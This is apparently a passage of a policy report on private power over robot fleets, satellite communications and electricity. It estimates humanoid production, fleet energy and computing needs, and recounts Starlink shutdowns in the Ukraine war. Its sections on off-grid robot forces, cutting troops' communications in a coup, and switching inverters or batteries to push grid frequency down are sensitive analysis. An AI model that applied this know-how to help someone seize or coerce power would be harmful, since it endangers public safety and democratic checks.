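
Ukraine is much closer to its goal, though sources disagree on how many robots it has ordered. *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) reports that the Defence Ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots by late August, almost twice as many as in all of 2025. BGR gives 25,000 orders for the first half of the year alone. Neither figure shows how many robots were delivered.

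The drone figures are the best evidence against Brooks's view that hardware always spreads slowly. Ukraine's output rose 900-fold in three years, nearly tenfold each year. But small drones are simple products, and Ukraine was fighting for survival. More than 500 companies shared the work, up from seven in 2022, so no single company owned all the production.

Production of ground robots is just as scattered, with about 270 Ukrainian makers and 550 models. A Ukrainian officer complained that even the bolts and power connectors differ. Bidochko is more positive and thinks common standards increasingly let the machines work as a single fleet. They may both be right, since shared software can coordinate robots that have no spare parts in common. A single owner would find spare parts easier to manage, but Ukraine's example also suggests that whoever runs the coordinating software can direct a fleet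 without owning any of the companies that built it.

### How long until a million

Goldman Sachs projects that companies will ship between 50,000 and 100,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026, according to The Next Web. A single American owner would start much lower, because this forecast covers the whole industry and Chinese firms make a large share of them. The next table shows when the total built since the start of 2026 would pass one million, for several levels of 2026 output.

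| Output in 2026 | If output doubles each year | If output triples each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 (high forecast, whole world) | 2029 | 2028 |
| 50,000 (low forecast, whole world) | 2030 | 2029 |
| 10,000 (one hypothetical large maker) | 2032 | 2030 |
| 1,000 (one hypothetical slow starter) | 2035 | 2032 |

For example, if 50,000 robots are built in 2026 and output doubles each year, production reaches 100,000 in 2027, 200,000 in 2028, 400,000 in 2029 and 800,000 in 2030. The total built from 2026 onward is then 750,000 by the end of 2029 and 1.55 million by the end of 2030. If output triples each year instead, the total reaches 2 million by the end of 2029.

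A company that makes 1,000 robots in 2026 starts at one-fiftieth of the low world forecast, but if its output doubles every year, it reaches the same scale only five years later than a company that starts at the forecast level. Such rapid growth seldom lasts, though. A maker that tripled its output for three years and then grew at only SpaceX's 38 per cent a year would take far longer than the table shows.

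The table also does not account for robots wearing out. This hardly matters while output doubles every year, because more than half of all the robots ever built are less than a year old. It would matter a lot once growth stopped, or if an opponent started destroying the robots.

### Parts that could hold up production

A humanoid needs many actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move its joints. The Phantom's upper body can move in 19 independent ways. If each needs its own actuator, a million Phantoms would need 19 million actuators for their upper bodies alone. Foundation designs its own actuators, but that does not solve the problem of making them by the million. The three outside firms that Tesla certified to mass-produce Optimus components are all Chinese.

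Robot hands are hard to make because a useful one needs many small moving parts and sensors in very little space. If Brooks is right about robot dexterity, the obstacle is partly that nobody has a design good enough to be worth making in millions. Whoever developed one first might control the supply of capable hands until competitors copied the design.

The strongest compact motors use rare-earth magnets. China refines most of the world's rare earths and makes most of the magnets, and in 2025 it started to require export licences for some of them. The Chinese government could therefore cut off an American robot maker's supply, especially if it suspected a military use. This power is a check on private fleets in the United States, but the Chinese government would use it for its own reasons and would have little reason to use it against a Chinese owner whom it favoured.

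Wheeled robots avoid part of the problem because they need fewer actuators and often no hands. An owner who wanted many robots quickly would therefore have one more reason to choose them.

### Robots that build robots

The number of robots could grow much faster if robots did the work of building them, which is part of the industrial explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. How much faster depends mainly on how productive the robots are.

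Suppose that making one robot, including all its parts, takes a year of one person's work. If a robot does five people's work, as Musk has guessed for Optimus, it can make five more each year. A fleet that did nothing else would grow sixfold each year, and 1,000 robots would become a million in about four years. If a robot does half a person's work, the fleet would grow by 50 per cent a year and take about 17 years to reach a million. An owner who wants to earn money can't use every robot this way. With one robot in ten making robots, the fleet would grow by 50 per cent a year if each robot does five people's work, and by 5 per cent if each does half a person's.

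This calculation holds only if robots can do every job involved, from mining to final inspection, and if the supply of factories, machine tools, chips and magnets grows fast enough. Robots cannot yet do all of those jobs. If they did 90 per cent of the work, making a million robots a year would still take about 100,000 people, unless the remaining jobs also became quicker. Those people would know how many robots were leaving the factory, and many of them could stop the production line.

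## How much energy and computing a large fleet needs

A million humanoid robots would probably use less electricity than one of the largest AI data centres. Nobody is close to owning that many. Tesla makes several hundred a week, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, and at that rate a million would take decades. A million is a convenient number for the arithmetic because energy use scales with fleet size, so a fleet of 10,000 would need a hundredth as much.

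### Electricity

Assume that a robot has a 2 kilowatt-hour battery pack and draws 500 watts on average while it works. The pack then lasts four hours. Assume also that the robot works 16 hours a day, so it gets through four full packs, or 8 kilowatt-hours. A million robots would use 8 gigawatt-hours a day, which averages out at about 333 megawatts around the clock. (Charging wastes some electricity. If a tenth goes to waste, the average rises to about 370 megawatts.)

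For comparison, Colossus 2, the data centre that SpaceX acquired with xAI, has a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, puts San Diego's average power use at about 800 megawatts. The next table shows how the result changes with the robot's average power draw.

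| Average draw while working | Hours per pack | Million robots, energy per day | Million robots, average power | Compared with Colossus 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 W | 8 | 4 GWh | 167 MW | 18% |
| 500 W | 4 | 8 GWh | 333 MW | 35% |
| 1,000 W | 2 | 16 GWh | 667 MW | 70% |

The data-centre figure is an estimate of the most power the chips could draw, excluding cooling. Epoch AI says that about 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If Colossus 2 is at the bottom of that range, its chips could draw about 676 megawatts, and the robot fleet would draw roughly the same amount at one kilowatt per robot.

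Makers' own numbers mostly support the 500-watt assumption. Figure, a Californian robot maker, says in *F.03 Battery Development* that its newest humanoid runs for five hours at peak performance on 2.3 kilowatt-hours, an average of 460 watts. When Tesla presented its Optimus prototype in 2022, Teslarati reported that it used about 100 watts sitting and 500 watts walking briskly. Heavy work takes more power. Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026) reports that its Atlas humanoid lasts four hours on a charge but only two when it lifts heavy loads. An unsigned trade article, *The Humanoid Robot Bottleneck Is the Battery* (2026), reports that a later Optimus gets about two hours of active work from 2.3 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 1,150 watts, so the table's bottom row is plausible.

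Guards would need much less power than labourers. *Stay Seated* (2026), a paper about teaching a humanoid to roll around on an office chair, measured 111 watts while the robot stood still and 101 watts while it sat. These were single one-minute trials on a machine with a small battery (421 watt-hours), so a full-size robot could differ. If a guard walked for four of its 16 hours at 500 watts and stood for the rest at 100, it would average 200 watts. Using its hands would raise that average, since the arms can take a significant share of a humanoid's power during handling work, according to *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1* (2026).

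Electricity is also cheap compared with the robots. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 80 cents a day for the 500-watt robot and about $290 million a year for the whole fleet. The same amount would buy fewer than 2,000 of Foundation's Phantoms.

### Charging points and spare packs

The harder problem is getting the energy into a million separate packs, four times a day, wherever the robots happen to be.

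Assuming a robot charges at 2 kilowatts, as Figure's does, a 2 kilowatt-hour pack takes an hour to charge, and each robot spends four hours a day plugged in. With good scheduling, a charging point could be in use 20 hours a day and serve five robots, so the fleet would need 200,000 charging points. If every robot had its own charging point and they all came off shift together, they would draw 2 gigawatts, six times the daily average and about twice the capacity of Colossus 2.

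Spare battery packs let robots keep working while empty packs charge. Boston Dynamics says that Atlas can swap its own battery in under three minutes and so work around the clock. A pack takes an hour and a half to charge and lasts four hours, so a million robots working non-stop would need at least 375,000 spares, or 750,000 if they were all lifting heavy loads. Assuming 2 kilowatt-hours per pack, the robots and 750,000 spares would together hold 3.5 gigawatt-hours of cells, about 7 per cent of the storage that Tesla deployed in the year to September 2026. That quantity is manageable, although Tesla says in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that battery supply limits its car production. Cells for humanoids also have to deliver short bursts of high current, and *The Humanoid Robot Bottleneck Is the Battery* says that repurposed car cells don't work for this.

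Makers can't simply fit bigger packs. According to the same article, the extra weight makes the hips and knees work harder, which uses up part of the added energy and, beyond some size, all of it. If a robot works for two hours and then charges for one, as the article assumes, two robots should be enough to cover a single job over two shifts, but the article gives the number as three or four.

In ordinary business, customers supply most of the charging network. Atlas charges from a 110-volt supply, which Boston Dynamics says avoids any rewiring. Suppose a million robots worked in 10,000 warehouses, a hundred in each. At 500 watts per robot, each warehouse would need about 33 kilowatts on average, roughly as much as five home car chargers. Many warehouses could manage that with their existing supply, but the customer could also unplug the chargers.

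A fleet that left those buildings would have to carry its own energy. Sacra's *Figure AI*, a profile by an investment research firm, says that Figure's robot walks at 1.2 metres a second and runs for five hours. If it only walked, it could go about 11 kilometres from its charger and still return, much further than Brooks's account of humanoids would allow. This estimate relies on the runtime that Figure itself reports.

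Batteries are heavy for the energy they store. If a finished pack stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a robot that uses 8 kilowatt-hours a day needs 40 kilograms of batteries, whereas a soldier's daily rations hold about 4 kilowatt-hours and weigh perhaps 2 kilograms. A force of 10,000 robots in the field, Davidson's low figure for a drone coup, would need 400 tonnes of charged packs a day, and trucks would have to take the empty ones back. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade took a month to move a smaller load by ground robot. Diesel generators would cut the load to about 23 tonnes of fuel a day, assuming 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity from each kilogram, but generators are noisy and hot, and the owner would depend on someone continuing to sell the fuel.

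Charging sites are also easier to attack than the robots. An opponent who destroyed a depot would not need to attack the robots that relied on it, because they would run out of power within about four hours. The owner could spread charging over many small sites, but would then have to guard them all. Guarding 10,000 sites with ten robots each would take 100,000 robots, a tenth of a fleet of one million.

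### On board or in a data centre

Some of a robot's computing has to run on the robot itself. A walking robot has to correct its joints hundreds of times a second, and a message to a distant data centre and back can take tens of milliseconds, by which time the robot may already be falling. When a robot grasps an object, its fingers also have to react while the object is slipping. A data centre can handle planning and language, because a robot can usually wait a second or two to learn which shelf to clear next or what a person has just asked it to do.

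The power needed for remote computing depends mostly on how many robots can share a chip. Suppose each robot kept one data-centre accelerator, a chip specialised for AI, busy all the time, and each accelerator used 1 kilowatt. A million robots would then need 1 gigawatt, slightly more than Colossus 2 has. If ten robots shared each accelerator, the fleet would need 100 megawatts. If all the models ran on board, the fleet could operate without a data centre, and the robots' battery packs would supply the electricity for computing as part of the 500 watts.

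The 1-kilowatt assumption is reasonable for good American chips but too low for some others. Nvidia rates its H100, which Epoch AI uses as a unit of computing power, at up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server brings each chip's share to a little over a kilowatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) gives 170 megawatts for a Huawei site at Horinger in China with the computing power of 81,000 H100s, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that rate, computing for a million robots, with one H100 equivalent each, would need 2.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would have the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, so the same fleet would take up about 70 per cent of it.

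Sharing computing works best when robots need it at different times. If robots in separate warehouses each used the large model for six seconds a minute, at staggered times, ten of them could share one accelerator with little waiting. In a coordinated operation, thousands of robots could meet the same locked door or roadblock and all need the model at once. Waymo's cars produced a similar surge of requests during the San Francisco power cut, although those requests went to people. An owner who wanted a fleet to act as a force would therefore need more spare computing than one who ran it as a business.

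Current humanoids already do a lot of their computing on board. Sacra describes Helix, which turns camera images and spoken instructions into movements for Figure's robots, as an onboard system. Atlas uses Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder, and customers can run the software that manages a fleet of Atlas robots on their own premises instead of in the cloud. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* reports from Tesla's October earnings call that the company plans to put its next chip, the AI5, into Optimus around April 2027, with about ten times the computing power of the AI4. Optimus has relied on Grok for speech, so Tesla hasn't moved everything on board, but the AI5 would let it move more.

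It is hard to say how much power these onboard computers use. 42HOW's *Is the battery of Tesla's robot sufficient?* gives a rough estimate of 300 watts for the AI of a working robot, and 36 watts for Tesla's driving chip. The 300 watts would be more than half of the robot's total power use. Not every humanoid's AI uses that much, since the robot in *Stay Seated* drew only 111 watts in total while standing, though it may have been running a much simpler model.

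### When the link drops

Armies already have to supply power and computing for drones and uncrewed boats. Small Wars Journal's *The Power Trap* (2026), by Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, sorts military AI by how much power and connectivity it needs. Swarm tools that follow a plan computed in advance use little power on board. Systems that recognise targets with an onboard camera need steady computing but little connectivity. Decision aids built on large language models need a constant, fast connection to distant servers and can degrade quickly without one.

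Mako writes that most American plans assume a mix of onboard and remote computing, and he sees the most trouble with this approach. In recent US exercises in the Pacific, electronic warfare cut forward AI systems off from the rear. The machines switched to onboard processing, and drones that used to stay up for hours quickly drained their batteries. He adds that in Ukraine, forward generators, small local grids and solar arrays have struggled to supply such loads for long. Large crewed vehicles with their own generators cope better.

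Small Wars Journal gives no wattages, and Mako is arguing for more spending on satellite communications, but the mechanism can be applied to a humanoid. Suppose that losing the link adds 300 watts of onboard computing to a robot that was drawing 500 watts. Its battery would last two and a half hours instead of four. If the extra computing drew only 36 watts, the battery would last about a quarter of an hour less than the original four hours. A robot whose onboard computer is too small to run the model would have to stop or fall back on something simpler.

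According to Mako, China puts more effort into low-power chips and less into constant high-speed links. A private owner who expected jamming would have good reason to do the same, because in a crisis a small model that can stack boxes or watch a gate on its own would be more useful to him than a more capable one in a data centre he can't reach.

### Without the public grid

A fleet owner needs large batteries of his own mainly when grid power stops, either because of a blackout or because somebody has disconnected him. The next table shows how long different amounts of storage would power the 500-watt robot without recharging.

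| Stored energy | 10,000 robots | A million robots | Colossus 2's chips at full power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 GWh | 12 days | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| 10 GWh | 4 months | 30 hours | 11 hours |
| 50 GWh | 20 months | 6 days | 53 hours |

The last row covers the storage Tesla deployed in the year to September 2026. ESS News' *Tesla deploys 13.5 GWh of energy storage in Q2* (2026) puts Tesla's total deployments between 2016 and mid-2026 at 132 gigawatt-hours. Even that total would run a million robots for only 16 days, and most of those batteries belong to customers. But the batteries Tesla deploys in a week would run a force of 10,000 for nearly two weeks. An owner planning a short operation with a small force would hardly have to think about energy, apart from how to move it.

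The batteries would also have to be near the robots, because even a huge battery beside a data centre in Texas can't charge a robot in Ohio once the power lines between them are dead. With a hundred robots at each of 10,000 sites, each site would use 0.8 megawatt-hours a day. One Megapack, which holds roughly 4 megawatt-hours, would power a site for about five days. To give every site one, the owner would have to buy and install 10,000 Megapacks before the lines failed.

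To run the fleet for longer, the owner would need to generate electricity. If solar panels produced a quarter of their rated power on average, which is realistic only somewhere sunny, a million robots would need about 1.3 gigawatts of panels, covering about 30 square kilometres. They would also need a little under 5 gigawatt-hours of battery storage to get through a 14-hour night. Tesla produces about that much storage in a month, so batteries would be a modest part of the problem. A run of cloudy days would require more storage, and the panels would be impossible to hide. Gas turbines take up far less room but depend on a pipeline.

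Some companies want to be independent of the grid for ordinary commercial reasons. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that developers of the largest proposed AI campuses, which would use several gigawatts each, plan to build and run their own off-grid power supplies. Many of these campuses may never open. But an owner who built one for AI would have more than enough electricity for a million robots. Only robots close enough to plug in could use it.

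### Buying or owning

An owner could buy energy and computing for a very large fleet as long as other companies were willing to sell them. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. SpaceWar's *Beyond The Data Center* (2026), citing SpaceX's stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing under a contract that runs to May 2029. Each monthly payment is more than four times the assumed yearly electricity bill for a million robots, so the cost of computing would become a problem for a fleet owner long before the cost of charging.

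Much of the computing goes into training, which the owner can finish before a confrontation. A robot with its models on board would keep the skills from its last update even if every data centre shut down, though it would learn nothing new and might cope badly with surprises. An owner who expects to lose his suppliers is therefore better protected by putting the models on the robots than by owning a data centre, which would be another fixed site to defend and would drain his batteries several times faster than the robots would.

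The owner can't avoid needing electricity in the same way. With 10,000 robots, he could hold out for weeks on batteries bought as an ordinary customer and kept where the robots were. With a million, he could hold out for a few days before he needed his own power stations and a way to get the electricity to the robots.

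## What control of communications and power supply gives an owner

An owner who supplies other people's communications or electricity can stop their machines without using robots. SpaceX has done this in Ukraine, where both armies came to depend on Starlink to fly drones and aim artillery. A Starlink terminal is a dish about the size of a pizza box that connects to satellites in low orbit. SpaceX can choose which dishes get a signal, and during the war it has done so by location, by registration and by how fast they were moving.

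### Crimea and Kherson, 2022

In 2022 Musk refused an urgent Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink coverage as far as Sevastopol because he feared a major war. The Ukrainians had thought they already had coverage. In September 2023 CNN and The Washington Post, drawing on a forthcoming biography by Walter Isaacson, wrongly reported that Musk had secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea. They said Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack the Russian fleet had then lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to turn off, and Snopes (2023) recounts that Isaacson accepted this a day after the first reports.

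The Washington Post's correction, which Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia* reproduces, gives a slightly different account, in which Musk "had already disabled" coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast before the attack. Either way, Musk made the decision and Ukraine attacked without a connection. Musk also said that US sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval, and that he would have switched coverage on if President Biden had told him to, which Biden did not do. By Musk's account, then, the American president could have overruled him, but Ukraine could not.

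Reuters (2025) reported a more serious case from around 30 September 2022, during Ukraine's offensive to retake the Kherson region. Three people familiar with the order said Musk told a senior engineer to cut existing Starlink coverage there and in parts of Donetsk. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units that relied on it struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops in Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later took Beryslav and Kherson, so the shutdown seems to have only delayed the offensive.

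SpaceX called the Reuters report "inaccurate" but didn't say what was wrong with it. Musk had written a few months earlier that the company "would never do such a thing". Reuters relied on anonymous sources for its account of the order, although two named Ukrainians described losing their connections in the area, one for several hours and the other for several days. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic but learned little. The Pentagon had no contract for Starlink in Ukraine at the time and didn't sign one until mid-2023.

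### An outage that nobody ordered

On 24 July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. Protz's *Starlink back online overnight* (2025) reports that Michael Nicolls, a Starlink vice president, blamed a failure of the internal software that runs the core network. Ukrainian drone units postponed missions or flew without video, according to Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours* (2025). The outage was an accident, so there was no decision for a president or general to overrule, and the troops had to wait for SpaceX's engineers to fix it.

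A fault like this would also affect the owner's own machines. If SpaceX had connected a million robots through the same core software, they would all have lost their link when the Ukrainian drones did.

### Cutting off Russian forces

Russian troops had no official access to Starlink, but they bought smuggled terminals that front men had registered abroad. In late 2025 they began mounting the terminals on attack drones, which let operators steer by live video far behind the Ukrainian lines. Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, asked Musk to stop this use, and Musk reportedly agreed on their first call (Aris, 2026, in *Russia builds Rassvet satellite network to replace lost Starlink access*).

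SpaceX first blocked Starlink terminals that moved faster than about 90 kilometres an hour. At the start of February 2026 it switched off every terminal in Ukraine that wasn't on a list approved by the Ukrainian Defence Ministry. Kyiv could decide who connected only because SpaceX had agreed to enforce its list, and Russia had nobody to appeal to.

Some of the figures behind the large reported effects are weaker evidence than they appear. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day in the following week. But the average for January and February was around 180 a day, so the first count was unusually high and the later ones were close to normal. Estimates of the land Ukraine regained range from 49 to more than 200 square kilometres. Ukraine had also moved large forces into the area, which could explain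 part of the gain.

Soldiers disagreed as well. A drone operator told BBC News' *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* (2026) that the Russians had lost half their capacity to attack, while another soldier said the shelling continued as before. Russian officials claimed the loss hadn't affected their operations.

The evidence is better for long-range drones. Rubikon, the Russian drone unit that had been publishing videos of strikes deep behind the front, published none in the weeks after the block. A Ukrainian analyst told the BBC that Russian operators could no longer directly hit chosen targets 100 to 250 kilometres away. This is the use for which Russia had no ready substitute, so one would expect the largest effect here.

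The block also did damage indirectly. Ukrainian activists posed as people who could restore service, and Russian soldiers sent them the details of 2,425 terminals. Ukrainian artillery and drones then attacked many of the locations near the front.

### The speed limits of October 2026

In July 2026 Ukraine asked for Starlink to work over Russia so that its long-range drones could use it there. President Zelenskyy raised the request with Trump at the White House. Aris reports that Trump gave no clear answer and that Musk's side refused because it was "time to make a deal" with Moscow.

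Ukraine then lost some of its access. Its fast drones had stayed connected in February because they could use Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). On 14 October 2026, the Starshield terminals started losing their connections above 160 kilometres an hour. A day later they were failing at 60 to 80 kilometres an hour, and then the threshold rose again.

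Ukraine lost drones worth millions of dollars and cancelled many operations, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a Greek article based on the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka. The speed limits also interfered with the fast interceptors Ukraine uses against Russian attack drones. Ground robots travel well below all of these limits, so they presumably stayed connected. A speed limit can therefore weaken a country's air defence and long-range strikes while its supply robots keep running.

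It is still unclear who ordered the limits. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decide its limits (Ya Libnan's *Musk says Trump is ‘ultimately’ responsible for any curbs on Ukraine’s Starshield* (2026)). Reuters also traced the order to the White House. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk gave the order, while the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and Hegseth pointed to SpaceX's authority over its services (IBTimes UK's *'He Put It Back'*). Trump denied involvement. One of the Journal's sources said Musk had talked to Trump before imposing the limits, according to Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary. If so, the Reuters and Journal reports could both be partly right.

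The Journal also reported that Trump called Musk on 21 October and asked him to lift the restrictions. Three days later Ukraine measured stable connections above 400 kilometres an hour. If that account is correct, the president could get Musk to change the setting, but did so by asking. On 12 November Zelenskyy said the 160-kilometre limit was back, which SpaceX denied.

The confusion comes partly from the name. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, says the government buys the Ukrainian service from SpaceX and that it runs over the commercial Starlink satellites. He says this service is separate from the systems that the government owns (The Vanguard USA's *Himes Says Starshield Cuts Put SpaceX Contracts in Question* (2026)). If he is right, SpaceX must serve whomever its contract specifies, but its staff still operate the controls. Himes says his committee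 asked for an explanation several times and got no substantive reply.

This uncertainty could suit both a company's owner and a president who wanted to put pressure on an ally, since each could leave the other to take the blame. Ukraine took ten days to get its connections back, and more than a month after the limits began, Congress still didn't know whom to hold responsible.

### Withholding a service and commanding a fleet

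Withholding a service takes far fewer people than running a fleet. Musk reportedly gave the Kherson order to one engineer, and the staff who carried it out didn't have to go near the front. Even a highly automated force of 10,000 robots might need 1,500 supervisors. Withholding service also requires no weapons, and customers may spend hours unsure whether the outage is a technical fault. Ukrainian operators first blamed the weather for the October failures.

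An owner without a force of his own can shift the balance between two armies by switching off a network, but he can't replace either army, because a shutdown can't capture a building or arrest anybody. The Kherson shutdown helped Russia because Russian troops were there to take advantage of it, and the February block helped Ukraine because Ukrainian troops were.

An owner who controlled communications could do more with a small force. In Davidson's account, coup plotters can win only while loyal troops don't know that other units are loyal too. An owner could keep them from finding out by cutting their communications at the right moment. But the troops would have to rely on his network, and an army with its own radios, cables and satellites would be much harder to isolate.

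Anyone who can send a robot new orders can normally also stop it, but a company that supplies only the network or only the remote computing can stop someone else's robots without being able to direct them. The engineer Mothusi Pahl argues in the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *The Robot Is Not the Problem* that most AI for robots runs as a remote service because the models are usually too large to fit on board. He may overstate this for humanoids, since Figure's robot runs its main model on board.

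An owner can also use the threat to raise prices. According to Minval Politika's *Украина нарушила запрет Маска*, The Atlantic found that Starshield accounts for less than 1 per cent of the terminals at the front, and that nearly all of Ukraine's army uses ordinary Starlink despite SpaceX's ban on offensive use. During the October disruption, SpaceX offered the Pentagon a much more expensive contract. An ordinary connection can cost as little as $30 a month, while Starshield costs up to $25,000. At those prices, moving a thousand terminals to Starshield could raise the monthly bill from $30,000 to $25 million. The Atlantic suggests that Musk may have wanted this, but doesn't establish it.

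### Inverters and batteries

The power supply has a similar weak point in the inverter, the device that converts current from solar panels or batteries into the form the grid uses. Manufacturers routinely connect inverters to the internet to update them and diagnose faults. Chinese companies make most of the world's inverters.

In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts who take apart power equipment had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios in inverters and other devices in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. A hidden radio could bypass the firewall that a utility puts between its equipment and the internet. The report relied on two unnamed people, didn't name the manufacturers or establish how many devices the experts had examined, and gave no evidence that anyone had used the radios to attack a grid. A manufacturer could also have added a radio for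 maintenance, or left one in a circuit board designed for another product, without telling buyers.

According to the same report, somebody in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, in an episode connected with a dispute between the Chinese maker Deye and the American supplier Sol-Ark. Reuters couldn't determine how many stopped working. This is a better example of a private owner's power to deny service than the hidden radios, because it required only ordinary remote access and the dispute was commercial.

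Whether switching off many inverters could bring down a grid depends on how much power disappears at once. In Europe, the generators on a shared grid turn in step to keep the current alternating at 50 hertz. If supply suddenly drops, they slow down, and the frequency falls with them. The initial fall, in hertz per second, is

50 × lost power ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines).

Suppose 300 gigawatts of generators are running, and each stores enough energy in its rotation to supply its full output for five seconds. If the grid loses 3 gigawatts, the frequency starts to fall by 0.05 hertz per second. Operators in continental Europe plan for a loss of this size and hold 3 gigawatts of reserves that respond within 30 seconds. If the grid loses 30 gigawatts, the frequency falls by 0.5 hertz per second and drops from 50 to 49 hertz in about two seconds. At that point automatic systems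 start to disconnect customers to save the rest of the grid.

The security company Forescout estimated in 2025 that an attacker who controlled about 4.5 gigawatts of solar power could push Europe's grid frequency down to 49 hertz. Those 4.5 gigawatts are less than 2 per cent of the continent's solar capacity. The attack would work only when the sun is shining, because switching off solar panels at night removes no power from the grid.

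Batteries are more dangerous because they can switch from supplying power to drawing it. If a gigawatt of batteries does this, the grid loses two gigawatts. Tesla has deployed 132 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which could together deliver 33 gigawatts if each can run for about four hours at full power. But they are on separate grids on several continents, so they couldn't all affect the same one. Tesla provides software for many of its batteries, but there is no public figure for how many the company could switch against a customer's wishes.

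Even a successful attack on the power supply might cause only a short outage. After the nationwide blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, which investigators blamed on rising voltages and not a cyberattack, operators restored most of the supply within a day. Restoring power would be harder if an attacker could repeat the disturbance. But the owner of a solar farm can disconnect its modem to block remote commands and keep the panels running. A Starlink customer can't keep the service without SpaceX, because SpaceX owns the satellites.

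### How governments can cut off the owner

SpaceX also depends on governments, although some of their methods of restraining it work better than others. Russia has tried to jam Starlink for years. In 2024 Musk called this "a tough problem" and said SpaceX was spending significant resources on countering it. Starlink has thousands of satellites, so a terminal has many to choose from and an attacker usually has to interfere near the dish. Jamming could isolate a robot fleet at a few known sites, but a government would need many jammers to cover a country, and they could disrupt its own forces too.

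Jamming also wouldn't immediately stop robots that run their models on board, but Mako argues in Small Wars Journal that even forces designed to work alone need to connect occasionally to coordinate with each other and update their models. The robots in a jammed fleet would therefore gradually stop acting together. That might not matter for days if each robot guarded one door, but it could matter within minutes if they had to move through a city as a group.

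Licences constrain a company that wants to operate legally. SpaceX needs permission from the US Federal Communications Commission to use its radio frequencies, and from other countries to sell its service there. But the lack of a licence doesn't block a signal. Starlink had no licence in Russia, yet Russian soldiers in occupied Ukraine used smuggled terminals for about two years, until SpaceX cut them off using its own list of terminals.

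Ground stations connect the satellites to the rest of the internet, and any government can seize the ones on its soil. But Starlink satellites can pass data to each other by laser, so if a country closed its stations, its traffic could pass through those of a neighbour. The United States has much more power over the network because SpaceX has its headquarters, main launch sites and senior staff there. Unlike Ukraine, the US government could occupy the control rooms and either shut down the network or keep it running under new management.

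The federal government and SpaceX depend on each other, and neither has full control. Reuters put SpaceX's federal contracts at about $22 billion in 2025. When Trump and Musk quarrelled that year, Trump threatened to end government contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. Musk retracted his threat, but NASA's lawyers had already felt obliged to consider whether it counted as notice to end the contract. If Trump had carried out his threat, the government would have lost launches and communications for which it had few alternatives.

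Congress can also withhold money, but more slowly. Himes expects to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January 2027 and plans to hold back funds for particular SpaceX projects until the company meets conditions, according to Фокус's *Миллиардные контракты SpaceX под угрозой* (2026). January is at least two and a half months after the October limits. Withholding funds could make SpaceX more careful next time, but it couldn't have saved a drone that was already in the air.

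The owner of a network is therefore most vulnerable to his home government and least vulnerable to a foreign customer at war. If he fell out with the US government, he would risk losing the network within days. If he acted with its approval, as some accounts of October suggest he did, most of these checks would disappear.

### How long customers stay dependent

Within days, Russian troops replaced part of what they had lost with radios, field telephones and fibre-optic cables, all of which have drawbacks. Ukrainian soldiers could listen in on some of the radio traffic, and civilian radios needed repeaters beyond 10 to 15 kilometres. The dishes for Russia's own Yamal satellites were slow, expensive and so large that they gave away command posts. According to Ukrainian estimates in The Insider, Russia could need up to six months to rebuild its chains of command. In February, Kolomychenko (2026),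 in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected the loss to cause inconvenience and inefficiency but no collapse.

A full replacement takes years. Russia's planned equivalent, Rassvet, had roughly 40 satellites in orbit by August 2026, and a Ukrainian presidential adviser estimates that it needs 200 to 250 for continuous coverage. Its maker launched 16 in March and another batch at the end of July, a rate of about four a month. It would need to roughly triple that rate to have 250 by the end of 2027. Aris cites an engineer who thinks Russia could have a usable military service over Ukraine much sooner by concentrating its coverage there.

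Ukraine has had longer to find a substitute for Starlink but has become more dependent on it. Its officials have worried about Musk's control since 2022, but units kept adding Starlink to new machines because it was cheap, easy to use and usually worked. The nearest European competitor, OneWeb, has about 600 satellites and much clumsier terminals, according to The Kyiv Independent. In October 2026 a Ukrainian soldier told the BBC that there was "simply no alternative" (The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Big Boast Immediately Gets Humiliating Reality Check*). Short interruptions may preserve an owner's power, because service returns before customers have spent the money to switch.

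Other governments have watched this happen. Taiwan is developing its own satellite network, and Italian officials have asked for assurances that Musk couldn't shut them out. Poland pays for about half of Ukraine's donated terminals, but its own forces use several suppliers. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said in 2025 that a buyer wants the best product at the best price in peacetime, but duplicated systems in wartime. Duplicated systems cost money every year, even if no one ever cuts the service.

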